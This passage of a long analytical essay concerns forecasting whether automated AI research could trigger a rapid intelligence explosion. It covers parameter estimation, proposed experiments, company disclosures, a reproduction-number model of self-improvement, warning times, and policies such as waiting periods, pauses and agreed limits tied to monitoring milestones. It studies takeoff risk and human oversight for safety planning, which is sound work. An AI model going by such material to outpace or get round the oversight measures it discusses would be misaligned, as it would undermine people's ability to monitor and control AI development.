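Suppose that perfect measurements of past research showed that r was 1.3, before any correction for fixed compute. A forecaster might still have two models of what would happen next. In the first, better software lets researchers run more useful experiments on the same chips, so r stays at 1.3 after full automation and progress accelerates. In the second, the number of useful experiments is fixed, σ is 1 and labor's share is one-third, so r falls to 0.43 and progress slows down. If the forecaster considers the models equally likely, the chance of acceleration is 50%, and measuring r from past research again can't change it.

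The total uncertainty about ln r has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' averages

| Evidence about past r | Standard deviation within each model | Standard deviation between models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| One unbiased study | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited unbiased studies | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Perfect data on the past would reduce the total uncertainty by only about a fifth, because the two models differ by a factor of three whatever the past value of r. With such data, a forecaster who used only one of the models would see no remaining uncertainty and be far too confident.

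Data can shift weight from one model to another only if the models gave different probabilities to what happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several curves by how well each predicts held-out data, and it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. This comparison is a fair test of whether progress has sped up, but it can't separate two models that fit the past equally well and differ only in their predictions for a future with fixed compute.

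METR's estimate for Anthropic could help distinguish between models. Suppose the AI Futures Model gave a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November, and a rival model gave a 20% chance. If a forecaster began with equal confidence in both models and was certain that the speed-up was real, their confidence in the rival would rise to 83%. But if METR would always detect a real speed-up of this size and had a 20% chance of reporting one when the true figure was lower, the probability of such a report would be 23% under the AI Futures Model and 36% under the rival. The forecaster's confidence in the rival would then rise only to 61%.

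Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI, in which case the estimate could be wrong. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025. If AI agents were now doubling the speed of research on top of the gains from reasoning, we might expect two accelerations at one company, but each company seems to have had just one.

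The correct model may also be one that nobody has written down. When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence. About two years of the delay came from a smaller estimated effect of partial automation, partly because the project had accidentally left diminishing returns to research out of the earlier model. Adding experiment compute to the model accounted for another year. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular parameters.

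Forecasters can allow for such errors by adjusting a model's output. In August 2026, Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and Lifland moved its predicted dates later. Both did so partly to account for unknown flaws in the model. Lifland had also moved the earlier model's dates later for this reason, and the next revision supported that change. But METR's November report showed AI speeding up research sooner than the model had predicted. An allowance for unknown errors should therefore widen the forecast in both directions, unless the forecaster has a specific reason to think the model errs in one direction.

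## Which experiments and disclosures could narrow the uncertainty before automation?

Ho and Whitfill argue that theory, conceptual arguments and statistical analysis of existing records have taught us much of what they can, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. An experimenter can change staff, compute, data or algorithms while holding the rest fixed, a kind of variation that historical records lack. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to end the debate, since analysts could still fit the wrong model to good data.

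The two sides of the dispute would expect different results from such experiments, and from events that change one input without anyone planning it.

| Evidence | What it would help identify | Result if better software can sustain an explosion | Result if compute or data prevents one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with random amounts of labor and compute | σ, labor's weight and λ | More labor keeps speeding up progress on the same compute | More labor soon stops helping |
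| New methods tested in training runs of several sizes | How much measured progress depends on growing compute | Gains are similar at every size | Large gains appear only in large runs |
| Old and new data combined with old and new algorithms | The share of progress due to data | Algorithms explain most of the gain, or AI can improve the data itself | Data that people must supply explain most of the gain |
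| Chip supply slows while AI labor grows | σ | Algorithmic progress keeps its pace | Algorithmic progress slows |
| Laboratories with little compute | Whether research needs large experiments | They keep finding important methods | Important methods come mainly from laboratories with more compute |

### Random budgets for research teams

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign amounts of labor and experiment compute to teams. Companies normally give more compute to promising ideas, so ordinary records mix the effect of compute with the quality of the ideas. Random assignment would avoid this problem.

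An experiment could give some teams ten times the usual labor and compute. If they progressed x times as fast as usual, λ would be ln x / ln 10. Giving other teams more of only one input would then make it possible to estimate labor's weight and σ. Dividing λ by an estimate of r from the historical record would give β. But a trial of separate teams would miss some of the work that is duplicated across a whole field, so its λ might be too high.

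The experiment has to change the mix of inputs by a large factor. The table shows research effort when only labor rises and labor's weight is one-third.

| Increase in labor | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 10-fold | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
| 100-fold | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16 |

Luck also makes identical research teams progress at different rates. Suppose λ is 0.6 and their progress has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, a factor of about 1.65. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1 at the 5% significance level, a company would need about 65 normal teams and 65 teams with ten times the labor. If it only doubled the labor, it would need about 4,600 teams of each kind. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed field experiments inside AI companies as future work.

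### AI labor in place of human teams

Cunningham and colleagues also propose a cheaper version that uses AI agents as the labor. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day research campaign by AI agents that cost about $11,800, with 9% spent on running the agents themselves. Ten times as much AI labor on the same chips would raise the cost to about $21,000. Running 65 campaigns at each level of labor would cost about $2 million in total, though agents' results might vary more or less than those of human teams.

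*RSIGym* (2026) provides a test environment in which researchers can change an agent's budget while holding the rest of the setup fixed. To estimate σ, they would also have to vary AI labor independently of experiment compute. Several other experiments from 2026 are relevant to estimating σ, but none randomized these two inputs.

METR (2026) tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 chips at a time. The best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% speedup.

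Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs, but two human contributors who had set 25 records between them each spent only $3,000–4,000 on compute, while their labor was worth perhaps $90,000 at METR's rates. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is good evidence about small models that train in under two minutes, but it may not apply to research that needs larger runs. The agents' results don't identify σ either, because the agents spent more on both labor and compute as each run went on. Their progress may have slowed only because they ran out of good ideas.

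Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* comes closer to isolating the effect of better labor. It reports 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest, with eight chips per run. After 24 hours, Claude Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, while GPT-5.5 had closed 8%. This fivefold difference on the same hardware suggests that better researchers can get much more out of fixed compute. But Prime Intellect continued only the promising runs, and results varied a lot between attempts. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, so part of the difference may come from how well each model knew the existing literature.

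In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model. The correlation between the compute they used and people's ratings of their models was −0.21. One agent used only 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000. With ten agents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. The agents also chose how much of the budget to use, and a more capable agent may need less. Assigning budgets at random would remove this confounding.

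Current agents are also imperfect substitutes for human researchers. *ComputeWise* (2026) found that eight leading models spent only 52% of their GPU time on work their answers needed. An agent that wasted nothing could do almost twice as much useful work on the same chips, so an experiment with today's agents may underestimate how much better agents could do with a fixed supply of compute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents ran hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments without trouble, but they committed to unpromising approaches too early and did not substantively answer the research questions. If adding such agents brought little progress, the cause could be their poor judgment rather than a lack of compute.

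### Asking research managers

The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. In principle, the three answers determine λ, labor's weight and σ. The answer for both gives λ, which converts the other two answers into research effort. If doubling labor multiplies effort by E_L and doubling compute multiplies it by E_C, then

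E_L^q + E_C^q = 1 + 2^q, where q = (σ−1)/σ

If labor's weight is one-third and the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is 0.5, doubling labor multiplies research output by 1.20, and doubling compute multiplies it by 1.50. If σ is 1, the multipliers are 1.26 and 1.59. Few managers could estimate hypothetical gains precisely enough to distinguish the two cases.

Questions about larger changes separate the possibilities better, but managers have less experience to draw on. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with five AI researchers about a 900-fold increase in research labor. The researchers thought progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. If λ is 1 and labor's weight is one-third, a 2-fold speedup implies a σ of about 0.64, and a 20-fold speedup implies about 1.15. The interviews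 therefore don't settle whether compute would become a hard limit.

Answers may also depend on what respondents have read. In its survey of technical workers, METR found that its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other subgroup. METR thinks this may be because its staff were thinking of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Do small-scale discoveries work at large scale?

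If researchers can find and check methods in small training runs, fixed compute is less of an obstacle. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Together, three methods that work at every scale cut the compute needed 3.5-fold. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training the small one. Josephson estimates that methods whose benefits appear only at large scale, mainly the Transformer and its derivatives, account for perhaps 99% of cumulative progress. But the tests used a single model size, so classifying methods by the scale at which they help relies heavily on earlier papers.

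A better test would measure the gain from each method at several sizes. Suppose the gain is proportional to T^κ, where T is training compute and κ (kappa) is zero for a method that works equally well everywhere. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. These figures imply

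κ = ln(26/6.3) / ln 30 = 0.42

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and κ is 0.42, software appears to become 1.9 times as efficient each year without any new discovery. Removing this effect from threefold annual progress leaves 1.6-fold progress, which lowers Ho and Whitfill's laboratory-based estimate of r from 0.96 to about 0.4.

This calculation extrapolates from tiny training runs to runs millions of times larger, so Epoch AI calls for similar tests with more compute. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, and *Athanor*'s price of $3.49 per chip-hour, a run of 10^23 operations would cost about $240,000. A well-funded outside group could afford several. A run 1,000 times larger would cost about $240 million, which supports Ho and Whitfill's concern that very few organizations can test methods at the frontier.

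Tests by outside researchers would still be valuable if medium-sized runs predict the results of larger ones. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that an experiment leading companies call small may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most independent researchers have. Tests at several sizes could show how small an experiment can be and still predict the full-scale result.

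### Separating data from algorithms

Researchers could separate these two sources of progress by training four models: one with old algorithms and old data, one with only new algorithms, one with only new data, and one with both. Suppose new algorithms alone cut the compute needed 4-fold, new data alone cut it 5-fold, and both together cut it 30-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 20, so the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from using the new algorithms and data together. Analysts could then match each part of the gain to the effort that produced it when they estimate r. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether better data also help more in larger runs.

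AI companies would have to run the most informative version themselves, because outsiders lack their training data. But the NanoGPT speedrun already shows what algorithms can do without better data, since its rules fix both the dataset and the chips. From January 2025 to April 2026, contributors cut the training time by 57%, roughly a twofold speedup per year, mostly with original ideas. METR found that each 1% improvement took about the same amount of work throughout, which would put β near zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of the work involved are rough.

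### Figures that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues also list data that AI companies could measure and feasibly share. In the table, u is again the response of research effort to capability, and v is the response of capability to efficiency.

| Figure requested | What it would inform | Problem with existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth of efficiency, and so r | Outside estimates are uncertain |
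| Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately | Growth of research effort, and so r | Total staff may not track research staff |
| Spending on experiment compute, by field and over time | r and the strength of the compute bottleneck | Known shares refer to compute, not to all research spending |
| Spending on running AI models for research | r and u | No public data |
| Total research spending and an index of input prices | Growth of research effort, and so r | Compute gets cheaper while wages do not |
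| Efficiency gains at several scales | v | Estimates assume gains are the same at every scale |
| Progress per dollar by people, by AI agents and by both together on real training problems | u | Benchmarks differ from real research |
| Spending on training data | The contribution of data | Few estimates exist |

They also ask what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues likewise say that policymakers' first priority should be gaining insight into automation inside AI companies.

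Most of these figures would improve estimates of r or of the feedback loop's current strength. Annual averages would do little to separate λ from β, but monthly figures might, because the use of AI in research can change a lot within six months. Spending figures alone couldn't determine σ, and none of the requested figures measures the efficiency ceiling.

### Natural experiments

If chip production reached its limits while AI labor kept growing, the mix of research inputs would change, creating a natural experiment. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* counts continued acceleration under those conditions as strong evidence that labor drives progress. This has not happened yet, because the world's stock of AI chips is still growing quickly.

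A slowdown in chips alone would reveal little about σ. Suppose that, on Ho and Whitfill's figures, growth in OpenAI's compute spending halved from 1.3 to 0.65 a year, after research effort had been growing at 1.15 a year. The table shows how fast effort would grow in the second year, with labor's weight at one-third.

| Growth of research labor | Growth of effort at σ = 1 | Growth of effort at σ = 0.5 |
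|---|---|---|
| 0.85 a year, as before | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 2.3 a year (tenfold), because of AI | 1.20 | 0.72 |

If labor grew as before, progress would slow by about the same amount in both cases. A forecaster could tell the two cases apart only if AI labor grew much faster than staff numbers have.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. If compute growth slowed but time horizons kept growing at the same rate, that would be evidence against the model. The evidence would be harder to interpret if companies moved chips from serving customers to research, or if smaller final training runs held capabilities back.

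Laboratories with little compute provide another comparison. DeepSeek trained its V3 model under US export controls, and the final run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's success suggests that good researchers can partly make up for scarce compute, but Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale. Muon is a clearer example of a discovery made with little compute. Its inventors developed this training method for NanoGPT, and other developers have since widely adopted it.

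Examples like these can mislead, because failed projects attract less attention and larger companies may already have found the same methods in secret. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking more systematically whether advances come mainly from the labs with the most compute or repeatedly from the same researchers. If ability matters more than compute, researchers who move to a lab with less compute should keep making discoveries.

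### Would the results apply to a takeoff?

A takeoff could increase research labor far more than any trial with human teams could. Experiments with AI agents can test more extreme ratios of labor to compute. At *Athanor*'s prices, a campaign with 1,000 times as much AI labor on the same chips would cost about $1 million. But the added labor would be more copies of today's agents, whereas AI researchers would also become more capable during a takeoff.

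A commenter on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* argues that an explosion may depend on a mental ability that AI can increase but people hardly can, such as developing good theories from very few experiments. Studies of human researchers would then reveal almost nothing about its effect. The post's author replies that early AI researchers may work much like a large human workforce, especially while people still manage them, so low returns to human research would make an early explosion less likely. That reply is a good reason to run the experiments, but low returns today would not rule out an explosion driven by later, more capable systems.

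Companies may also keep the results secret. An AI company that learned that labor could replace compute would have a commercial reason not to tell its competitors. According to the post, existing transparency laws mostly don't require companies to disclose such evidence, and it recommends that future laws do so. Outside evaluators could examine the records and publish only the estimated parameters, but redactions like those in METR's report on Anthropic would prevent other researchers from checking the estimates.

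## Could the decisive evidence arrive only once takeoff has begun?

Randomized trials, disclosures and natural experiments would show how AI research responds to more people, more compute and more copies of today's AI agents. Even if they all succeeded, they could miss the cause of a takeoff that depends on something neither people nor current AI systems can supply in large amounts.

### An ability that only AI can scale

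The strongest case that the decisive evidence could arrive only once takeoff has begun comes from a commenter on the January 2026 post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*. The commenter argues that an explosion may depend on some mental input to research that people can hardly increase. Researchers might never have recognized this input as a bottleneck, because it has always been there and barely changed.

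Besides the ability to theorize from very few experiments, the input could be the ability to train oneself in new mental skills. These skills would have no immediate use but, like basic science, would add up to something far more effective a million steps later. Or AI might quickly invent theoretical concepts that would take people 1,000 years to invent. In that case, watching human theorists for another five years would reveal nothing about the value of so much theory.

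If such an input exists, every estimate of r from human research comes from a period when that input was nearly fixed. The commenter compares relying on these estimates to using the number of years COVID-19 took to appear to predict how fast it would spread.

Data on AI systems have the same weakness until AI starts to scale the hidden input. If AI becomes able to replace human researchers and no explosion follows, we learn only that this level of capability isn't enough. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an explosion will begin at one of the next ten levels of AI capability, with each level equally likely, and a 50% chance that it won't begin at any of them.

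| Levels passed without an explosion | Chance that one begins at a later level | Chance that one begins at the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 7% |
| 8 | 17% | 8% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

The overall chance of an explosion falls slowly, while the chance of one at the next level rises because the remaining probability is spread over fewer levels. The commenter also expects the overall chance to take a long time to become very low. By then companies would have much more hardware, so it would no longer be clear that an explosion came from software alone.

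The post's author agrees that human data may be of little use for understanding research late in a takeoff, but says the first AIs to do research may still work much like people. The author also expects to observe the returns to AI labor directly as AI takes over more of the research, and predicts "reasonably decisive evidence by 2030".

The commenter answers that the returns to such ordinary labor would be too slow to cause a software intelligence explosion. AI companies would earn tens of trillions of dollars and buy 100 times as much compute before superintelligence arrived. On this view, even accurate measurements of ordinary returns describe the wrong stage of the process.

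The author's reply works well for an explosion that builds gradually, but not for one that starts abruptly at some threshold of ability. Neither side has direct evidence about whether a hidden input exists. Evaluators could look for at least one candidate for this input before takeoff by counting how many experiments successive AI models need to reach the same result. A sharp fall in that number from one generation to the next would suggest that AI had begun to scale the ability to learn from few experiments. New mental skills that become useful only after a million steps would be much harder to detect early.

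Even the author's date of 2030 for decisive evidence may be too late. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher ranged from early 2027 to mid-2028. If these forecasts are right, AI will have taken over AI research before the evidence arrives.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a similar number for AI research.

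Suppose a discovery puts a company's AI slightly ahead of its expected path. The company has now used up some of the easier improvements, so further progress is harder and the lead starts to shrink. But the better AI also helps researchers build the next system, which adds to the lead after a delay. The reproduction number, here called Q, compares the two effects:

Q = (gain in research productivity from better AI · share of that gain that reaches the next system) / increase in difficulty

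Small leads grow from one development cycle to the next if Q is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. The share of results that reaches the next system depends on the whole company, not just on how much the AI does without human help. If most of the AI's results fail their tests, the share can be low even when the AI works alone. Heavy human involvement is compatible with a high share if people check and adopt good results efficiently.

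This threshold is closely related to the condition r · u · v > 1 that Cunningham and colleagues derived. Burtsev adds the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research, which determines how quickly the feedback becomes visible. If a lead grows at a rate m, then

m + h = h · Q · e^(−m·D)

where h is the rate at which increasing difficulty alone would shrink the lead, and D is the delay in years. The table sets h at 1 a year, so that a lead would shrink by 63% in a year without feedback, and D at half a year.

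| Q | Growth rate of the lead, m | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.07 a year | Halves in 10 years |
| 1.1 | 0.065 a year | Doubles in 11 years |
| 1.5 | 0.29 a year | Doubles in 28 months |
| 2 | 0.53 a year | Doubles in 16 months |
| 4 | 1.20 a year | Doubles in 7 months |

The change is gradual when Q passes 1, because m rises smoothly through zero. A lead of 10% that has already been through a few cycles would grow to 11.4% in two years if Q were 1.1, and shrink to 8.7% if Q were 0.9. Existing estimates of efficiency are far too rough to reveal such a small difference.

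### Why fast progress proves little

In Burtsev's model, extra money, staff and compute speed up all research. Improvements arrive sooner, but the easy ones also run out sooner, so Q stays the same. With Q at 0.9, a company could progress ten times as fast and its leads would still shrink. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove self-amplification. A company with Q at 1.1, whose research does amplify itself, might also appear to progress normally for years.

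When Q is above 1, faster research does speed up the amplification, but only up to a point. A company still has to wait for each improvement to return as a better research tool. As research gets faster, m approaches a limit:

m = ln Q / D

With Q at 2 and a delay of six months, making research ten times as fast would cut the doubling time of a lead from 16 months to 7. The doubling time could not fall below six months unless the delay were also shortened.

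Burtsev simulated several futures that differ only in how strongly better AI raises research productivity. Without that feedback, the simulation reaches human-level AI after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. The peak values of Q in the table follow from Burtsev's formula.

| Strength of feedback | Peak value of Q | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
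| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row, feedback never amplifies itself but still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In the third, Q barely rises above 1 and falls below it again well before human-level AI, yet the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 12 years instead of 72. An analyst who waited for unmistakable self-amplification would miss both speedups.

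The dates have little value as forecasts, because Burtsev set the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys that put human-level AI around 2050 and chose the feedback strengths to show different patterns. Existing data don't separately identify the gain from better AI, the share of that gain that reaches the next system, or the increase in difficulty. Burtsev therefore recommends measuring all three directly over successive development cycles, along with the length of the cycle, instead of judging from the slope of a benchmark.

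Measurements at one company may not be enough, because companies learn from one another. Suppose three companies each have an internal Q of 0.6 and gain another 0.25 from improvements at each of the other two. Their joint reproduction number is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.1. An evaluator who looked only inside one company would find 0.6 and conclude that progress was far from sustaining itself, even though the industry as a whole had already crossed the threshold of 1.

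### How much time would a warning leave?

The law of motion from the first section lets us compare the time needed to detect an acceleration with the time left afterwards. After full automation, if compute is fixed and experiments are not a bottleneck, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the doubling time falls linearly towards zero, where the equation breaks down. The growth rate is 1.5 times its initial value after one-third of the time to that point, 2 times after half, and 10 times after 90%.

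In the slow case below, λ is 0.6, β is 0.5, and efficiency initially grows threefold a year, a continuous rate of 1.1. In the fast case, λ is 0.8, β is 0.4, and automation immediately triples the growth rate to 3.3.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Progress becomes 1.5 times as fast | After 3.0 years | After 3.0 months |
| Progress becomes ten times as fast | After 8.2 years | After 8.2 months |
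| Time between the two if analysts notice the first after two months | 5.0 years | 3.2 months |
| Time between the two if analysts notice the first after nine months | 4.4 years | None |

A nine-month delay hardly matters in the slow case. In the fast case, progress would already have been ten times as fast for almost four months when analysts reported that it was 1.5 times as fast. The slow case may also never reach a tenfold speed-up, because efficiency would first have to rise ten-billion-fold, which could exceed the efficiency ceiling.

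The time people need to respond doesn't shrink when AI progress speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. A key meeting on the emergency use of Pfizer's vaccine was held almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because regulators must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. A month is about a third of the 3.2 months left in the fast case. The paper compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to people being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

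A takeoff that starts slowly can still speed up, because Q can rise as companies get better at turning AI-generated research into new systems, or when a new method makes improvements easier to find. A forecaster who correctly measured a Q of 1.1 might therefore expect to have a decade but end up with much less.

### Predicting the later stages from the early ones

Researchers could gain time by learning to predict a takeoff from its first stages. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would use early data on self-improvement to predict its later course, including when it would level off. The idea comes from existing scaling laws, which predict how AI models improve with more compute. Those laws have worked very well over limited ranges, though some simple versions have failed.

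The law of motion already gives a basic prediction of this kind. In the slow case, the doubling time of efficiency falls from 7.6 months to 5.0 months in the first three years. Extending that decline in a straight line puts the breakdown of the equation about nine years after the start. But if each measurement of the doubling time has an error of about 10%, the predicted date ranges from roughly seven to thirteen years after the start. Better measurements would narrow this range, but only if the decline stayed linear.

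Researchers can also test ordinary scaling laws repeatedly, by training many models of different sizes and checking each prediction on the next model, but they will observe only one takeoff. They could partly make up for this by letting AI agents improve small models over several generations, repeating the process at different scales, and testing whether the early generations predict the later ones. These trials might still miss an ability that only larger models have.

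A plateau would be harder to predict than an acceleration. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when obstacles will start to slow automated AI research. As with the efficiency ceiling, a distant limit may have almost no effect on early data. They still recommend tracking measures of automation and possible obstacles, because this requires few resources and could greatly improve forecasts.

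### Which parameters can be narrowed first?

Some of the unknowns need only better records, while others need conditions that don't exist yet.

| Unknown | Evidence that would narrow it | Earliest likely time |
|---|---|---|
| r for human research | Figures on training compute, staff and spending | When companies publish them |
| Current strength of the feedback loop | Trials of uplift and comparisons of successive models | During partial automation |
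| σ when labor rises about tenfold | Research teams with random budgets | Soon after a company runs the trial |
| λ and β separately | A sharp change in research effort | About two years after the change if λ is 0.6, later if it is smaller |
| σ when labor rises 1,000-fold or more | Capable AI researchers working with scarce compute | Around full automation |
| r for AI that surpasses human researchers | Several generations of such AI | After takeoff has begun |
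| The efficiency ceiling | A slowdown close to the limit | Possibly near the end of takeoff |

The evidence about how a takeoff starts therefore arrives before the evidence about how far it goes. A low r for human research and a σ well below 1 would make an explosion less likely in the first years of automation. High values would make a rapid start more likely but leave the peak speed and total gain almost as uncertain as before.

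Good evidence on σ could arrive before good evidence on λ, even though companies' growth records already contain some information about λ. A company can test σ at any time by changing its teams' budgets, but better evidence on λ requires waiting for about two more years of data. If AI is already raising research effort sharply, records from 2026 to 2028 may be enough to separate λ from β, but full automation could come within the same period.

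### Companies will probably know first

An AI company sees the results of a training run as soon as the run ends, while the public may wait most of a year. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal figures on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the results for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the trend broke in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

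The figures became public about nine months after the break. At the new rate, perplexity falls as much in nine months as it did in five years at the old rate. The faster fall doesn't show that AI sped up the research, because larger training runs also reduce perplexity. But OpenAI had the data to examine that possibility long before the public did.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but says the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. A company in a closer race might withhold such figures. For this reason, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* suggests that publicly available evidence might be particularly important.

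Statements by company leaders can come before data. In September 2026, before METR published its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, the company's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. He had access to internal results, but outsiders couldn't check his statement or use it to estimate a parameter.

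Evaluators who work inside companies could shorten the delay. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require all leading AI companies to do the same. In the fast case above, a warning after two months instead of nine would give seven more months of notice. But the evaluators would have to be free to report the acceleration, and those at different companies would need to combine their findings to detect feedback that runs through the whole industry.

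### Acting early, waiting or setting triggers

Decision-makers may have to choose whether to prepare before anyone knows r, σ or the ceiling, because some preparations take longer than a fast takeoff would allow. Suppose preparing takes one unit of resources and would prevent a loss of 20 units if takeoff turned out to be fast. Preparation is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fast takeoff is above 5%. Evidence that arrives only after such a takeoff has started can't improve that decision.

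MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some measures, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies stress that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they don't ask for an immediate slowdown.

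Waiting has advantages too. If takeoff is slow, decision-makers will learn a great deal and still have years to respond, so a slowdown imposed now would needlessly delay AI's benefits. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Rules written too early may also target the wrong thing. A comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* warns that a bad implementation could make matters worse.

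These arguments apply to different measures. Building ways to monitor AI research, giving evaluators access and negotiating agreements take a long time and delay few benefits, so it makes sense to begin them early. Stopping a training run is costly but quick, so that decision is better suited to waiting for evidence. This approach works only if the evidence arrives in time and the people in charge are willing to stop the run.

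Anthropic has already taken some early action. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. No safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves AI capabilities. Amodei proposes an initial legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

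*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much time such measures would add. Lifland's figures for the waiting periods assume that companies apply them throughout takeoff.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
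| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | Full automation about 2 months later, for waits of 60–90 days | 126 days later |

The two sets of estimates agree, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's model. The delays are short because research continues in the meantime. Gould and Bostock point out that researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one.

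Burtsev's equation gives a similar result. A 60-day wait lengthens the delay D from 0.5 to about 0.66 years and leaves Q unchanged. With Q at 2 and h at 1, the doubling time of a lead rises only from 16 months to 18. If research were extremely fast, the doubling time would rise from six months to eight, a third longer. A waiting period therefore slows amplification proportionally more when research is faster, but it can't turn a self-amplifying process into one that dies out.

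Critics argue that the measures are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. Lifland also favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risks very small would take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so one country acting alone could gain only limited time.

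Setting triggers in advance is one way to postpone the burdensome step without leaving the decision to a crisis. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

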